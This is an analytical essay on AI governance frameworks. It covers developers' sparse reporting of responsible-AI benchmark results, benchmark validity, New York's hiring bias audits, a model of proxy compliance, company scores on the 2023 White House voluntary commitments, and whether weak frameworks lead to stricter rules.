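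The capability and responsible-AI tables each cover nine tests and seven models, which makes 63 possible results per table. Developers reported 36 of the capability results (57%) and only five of the responsible-AI results (8%). Stanford HAI notes that developers run safety tests internally but rarely publish results on benchmarks that allow comparison with other companies.

The report gives measurement difficulty as one reason for the gap. A fairness metric that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for medical diagnosis, so a single score can mislead. This justifies caution about BBQ, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. All 18 benchmarks produce scores, and resistance to misuse is easier to test the same way across models.

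Factual accuracy is also easy to score. The testing company Artificial Analysis asked 26 models 6,000 questions and measured how often each gave false information instead of admitting uncertainty. These hallucination rates ranged from 22% to 94%. Outsiders can therefore measure the rate for nearly every leading model, but a developer whose model scores 90% has an obvious reason not to advertise the result.

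Capability scores are different because a developer can advertise a high one. Chakraborti and colleagues found some evidence that competing on scores affects documentation. Among 789 open-source models on a popular Hugging Face leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of describing the model's risks. But in their larger sample of about 7,000 models, those with a published evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of describing risks. Publishing evaluation results therefore doesn't seem to reduce other documentation in general, though competing for rank might. Both results are correlations, and the leaderboard may have attracted developers who cared more about winning.

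### Whether the numbers measure what matters

The most popular numbers may not be the most useful, even if numbers help a framework to spread. A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence of the ability or behaviour it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences.

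Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two tests of it may measure different things. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The problem affects capability tests too. AIME, a mathematics exam that nearly all leading developers use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model could do well on them and still struggle with larger numbers.

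Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 84. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 percentage points. The gap of four points is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance. A chart would still show the second model in first place.

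The review relies on judgement, and its experts agreed only moderately when two assessed the same paper. Nor does it show that developers should stop using numbers, since a vague paragraph on safety can mislead readers as badly as a poor benchmark and is harder to prove wrong. But the review weakens any argument that a test must be good because everyone reports it, since developers can adopt a benchmark for convenience long before anyone has shown what it measures.

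### Cheap frameworks that failed and costly ones that spread

Employers published only nineteen bias audits in the first six months of New York's law, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The audit can cost less than $2,000 and produces a simple figure, the impact ratio, so it should have spread quickly if cost and measurability decide uptake.

Many employers may not have needed an audit, so the low count alone doesn't refute the claims. The clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it are better evidence against them, because the fee wasn't what stopped these clients. The number itself could have been the problem, since a ratio of 0.7 is much easier to use in a lawsuit than a paragraph about "some differences between groups". In nine of the 17 interviews by Groves and colleagues, auditors called the four-fifths rule a flawed target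 that they still had to address for their clients.

The Model Card Toolkit, a free program for producing model cards, also seems to have had few users. When Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub, they found one project that had made a card with it and 23 that had written one without it. Their search would have missed private use. The toolkit saves some formatting work, but that helps little if the hard part is deciding what to write.

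Red-teaming is also a counterexample, since it spread despite being slow and hard to score. A defender of the cost claim could reply that red-teaming costs less than launching a chatbot that helps a criminal or insults customers. That is reasonable, but it changes the claim from "cheap frameworks spread" to "frameworks spread when their benefits exceed their costs". To test the new claim, someone would have to estimate the benefits before seeing which frameworks companies adopt.

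The two management standards allow a rough comparison on price, since NIST's framework is free and ISO/IEC 42001 certification isn't. In the survey published by Stanford HAI, 36% of respondents named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible-AI practices and 33% named NIST's framework, so being free didn't give NIST's framework a clear lead. The survey doesn't show that companies were willing to pay for certification, though, because naming a standard as an influence is much easier than getting certified.

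## The case that frameworks are adopted when they change little

A manager can name a standard as an influence, as many did in the Stanford HAI survey, without changing anything at work. Some sceptics think that frameworks in general spread for this reason. Their argument goes like this:

1. Organisations need visible signs of responsibility, because customers, investors and regulators expect them.
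2. An organisation can produce the sign, such as a form or a committee, without the substance.
3. Buyers and regulators can't easily tell the difference.
4. So the versions of a framework that spread are those that leave decisions where they were.

The conclusion implies that demanding versions of a framework lose out to weaker ones, which is a stronger claim than that some adoption is symbolic. We therefore need to know which versions spread as well as whether companies obey them.

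### Older arguments about symbolic compliance

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. Organisations often "decouple" these structures from their daily work. For example, a company could list an AI ethics committee in its annual report but schedule the committee's meetings after launch decisions, so that it never delays a product.

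*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) examines how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. Because the laws were vague, employers could largely decide what counted as compliance, and they created diversity offices, policies and training. Their compliance staff came to treat discrimination as a business risk. Judges eventually accepted the offices and policies as evidence of compliance, even when little had changed for workers. Edelman found this more likely when a law is ambiguous, when nobody has a clear measure of outcomes, and when lawyers or other intermediaries interpret the law for employers.

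AI rules often meet these conditions. California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own danger thresholds, New York's bias audit has no pass mark, and law firms advise companies on both. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies the theory to AI, proposing that regulatory pressure produces more committees, roles and reports without a matching increase in control over what a company deploys. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

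### A model of proxy compliance

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) turn the argument into a mathematical model of an AI vendor and its customer. The vendor decides how easy its system is to inspect and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer buys only if the vendor meets a minimum standard of openness, such as a completed safety form, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence to act on.

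In this model, the vendor meets the minimum exactly, because being more open would cost money, win no extra sales and give the regulator more evidence. The customer also monitors less when switching to another vendor is expensive, because finding a fault is less useful if it can't credibly threaten to leave. With less evidence available, the vendor expects smaller penalties and spends less on preventing harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor satisfies the visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

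The vendor's choice follows a simple formula:

reduction in the chance of harm = (penalty / cost of prevention) × (ordinary exposure + audit exposure)

Ordinary exposure is the vendor's risk from its own documentation and its customer's monitoring. Audit exposure is the extra risk from independent audits. In the paper's example, which uses illustrative numbers, the penalty and the cost of prevention are both 1, and the chance of harm starts at 60%.

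| Situation | Ordinary exposure | Audit exposure | Reduction | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 0.23 | 0 | 23 points | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 0.33 | 0 | 33 points | 27% |
| Switching is easier, with independent audits | 0.18 | 1 | 60 points (the maximum) | 0% |

The audits alone account for the zero in the last row. With these numbers, an audit exposure of 0.42 would eliminate harm no matter how hard it was to switch, since 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60. But Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become ceremonial too, in which case they add little exposure. They also suggest mandatory incident reports and liability for the harm itself, which depend less on what the vendor chooses to reveal.

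In the model, paperwork does more good than the sceptics claim. Even if the customer never monitors the system, the minimum standard reduces the chance of harm by 18 points, and a higher minimum would reduce it further. The model also assumes that vendors gain nothing by exceeding the minimum, which doesn't fit IBM's score of 95 out of 100 on the transparency index.

More importantly, the model takes the minimum standard as given, so it explains why a vendor would do no more than a weak framework requires, but not why customers and regulators adopt weak frameworks. It therefore supports the sceptics' second and third premises but does not establish their conclusion.

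### What companies did after their White House promises

The voluntary commitments of 2023 offer a test of whether companies go beyond visible signs of adoption. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreeing 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

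The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
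| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score, for watermarking, is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%. The paper gives two figures for weight security, apparently because Palantir gets full marks in the table but none in the text.

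Some details fit the sceptics' argument well. Wang and colleagues found all 16 companies in a forum for sharing information, but only seven in one that shared information about risks. Every company reported what its models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. Salesforce said it was keeping its promise through a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

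A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Except for public reporting, the companies had promised to do these things, not to publish evidence that they had done them, and publishing details of how they protect model weights could help a thief. The missing safety evaluations are stronger evidence of a broken commitment because companies had promised to publish them, at least for models within the commitment's scope.

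The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, the companies that had to change least were the quickest to sign, as the sceptics would predict.

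### What the adopted versions left out

The sceptics' conclusion is about which versions survive, so it helps to compare early versions of frameworks with what organisations or governments later adopted.

| Framework | What the early version demanded | What survived | What was dropped or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment: AI Now's 2018 proposal and Canada's directive | Self-assessment, notice before purchase, public comment, access for researchers, and a right to challenge the assessment and block the system | Self-assessment and publication before launch | **Public participation:** no comment period. **Outside access:** an expert review at higher risk levels, with no continuing access. **Power to stop a release:** officials have it, the public doesn't |
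| Model card: the 2019 paper and Hugging Face's version | Intended uses, limits, and results for each relevant group | A public card, usually with a description of training | Results by group. The paper didn't demand public participation, outside access or a power to stop a release |
| Bias audit: New York's 2021 law and the 2023 rules | A yearly independent audit of tools that "substantially assist or replace" a hiring decision, with public results | The independent auditor, the yearly test and publication | Many tools that assist a decision without dominating it. The law never let a bad result stop an employer from using a tool |
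| Frontier safety framework: METR's 2023 proposal and California's SB 53 | A developer that responds when further scaling becomes too dangerous, and commitments that outsiders can check | A published framework that the developer must follow | **Outside access:** no independent audit. **Power to stop a release:** no threshold at which the developer must stop |

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues warned in AI Now's 2018 proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, that without oversight the assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". They wanted the public to be able to take an agency to an oversight body or to court. The 2023 directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instead preserves the government's right to have outsiders audit a vendor's software, and the government decides when to use that right.

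The table suggests that powers for outsiders are dropped first, though four well-known cases can't establish a general rule. Cost could also explain much of the pattern, because consultations and independent audits are expensive.

We can separate the two explanations by looking at requirements that take little work but constrain organisations, or that take a lot of work but constrain them little. Publishing Canada's questionnaire at the design stage would take very little work and expose departments to early objections, but the directive doesn't require it. Frontier developers publish long system cards that take a lot of work but don't commit them to delaying a release. Both cases fit the sceptics' explanation better than the explanation that frameworks are adopted when they take little work.

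But some frameworks that constrain decisions have spread. Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels, a requirement that AI Now's proposal didn't include. OpenAI's framework seems to have slowed the company's work on Astra. The sceptics can explain why constraints tend to weaken, but they overstate the case if they claim that only frameworks that change little survive.

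### Weak adoption as a first step

The main reply is that a weak framework may be worth adopting for what it makes possible later. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, raises the question of what conditions might make symbolic structures effective. Selbst gives several answers in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*.

First, a company that creates a compliance office, even for show, has to hire someone to run it. That person may start with little influence, but they have a budget, a job title and a reason to attend meetings. Edelman herself accepted that employees who believe in a law's aims can make symbolic structures more effective.

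Records can be useful even if many companies comply badly. If 20 of 100 lenders write honest impact assessments and 80 copy a template, a regulator could still learn from the 20 which kinds of data cause unfair refusals. Selbst argues that once enough companies have reported properly, further reports from similar companies add less and less information. A law that protects individuals is different, because each company that ignores it may leave someone without a remedy. A weakness in this argument is that the lenders with the worst systems have the least reason to report honestly, so the regulator may learn mostly about milder problems.

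Expectations can also spread between companies, because organisations copy successful rivals and professionals carry shared norms from job to job. Selbst cites research on American trucking, which found that companies with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to exceed environmental requirements. If leading AI developers treat thorough assessments as normal, others may follow. But compliance staff can also share ways to satisfy a rule cheaply, and Selbst admits that his hopes may be too optimistic.

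Frontier safety frameworks are the best recent example of voluntary policies leading to stricter legal requirements. California based its law on the companies' own policies, and Illinois will add independent audits in 2028. During the same period, however, Anthropic and OpenAI weakened some of their voluntary commitments.

Canada's directive also became stricter over successive reviews. An earlier version required departments to update an assessment when the system's functions or scope changed. The 2023 version also required scheduled updates and gave departments a year to bring existing systems into line. *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* then proposed covering more organisations. Because the reviews are compulsory, officials have a chance to fix the directive's weaknesses without waiting for a scandal.

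American environmental assessment stalled more seriously. The 1970 law set ambitious goals for protecting the environment, but Selbst recounts that by 1980 the Supreme Court had reduced it to a procedure that gave judges no power to reject a damaging project. Selbst partly blames the vagueness of the goals and recommends that laws on AI assessments include concrete minimum standards.

Reisman and colleagues note, however, that the environmental process has been credited with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental concerns and with informing the public. A framework can therefore remain purely procedural for decades and still have some effect.

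### How to tell a first step from an empty gesture

In its first year, a promising framework may look just like an empty one, because both produce documents and few visible changes. If the framework is a first step, its requirements should later get stricter, its staff should gain the authority to delay a launch, and records should show that they sometimes use it, whereas an empty framework will keep producing documents while the same faults recur. Most of the significant findings in the Belfer Center's study had no adequate public response, which is a bad sign, although companies may have fixed some problems privately.

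It can be hard to tell whether an assessment caused a change. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, discuss a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. A front-page news story about the pilot appeared while the assessment was under way. If a city changes its plans after such a story, either the assessment or the publicity could have caused it. Dated records of who raised a problem and who decided what to do about it would help show which it was.

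If incident reports double after a new rule, the systems may have become more dangerous or people may have become better at reporting. Burnat and Davidson suggest comparing a vendor's own figures with independent measurements. They predict that when outsiders gain more access, the gap should narrow and vendors should invest more in preventing harm.

The Illinois audits could provide such a test if auditors publish comparable results. Suppose a developer reports in 2028 that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, but the auditor measures 90%. If both figures are 90% two years later, the developer has become more honest but its model is no safer. If both are 98%, the model has improved as well.
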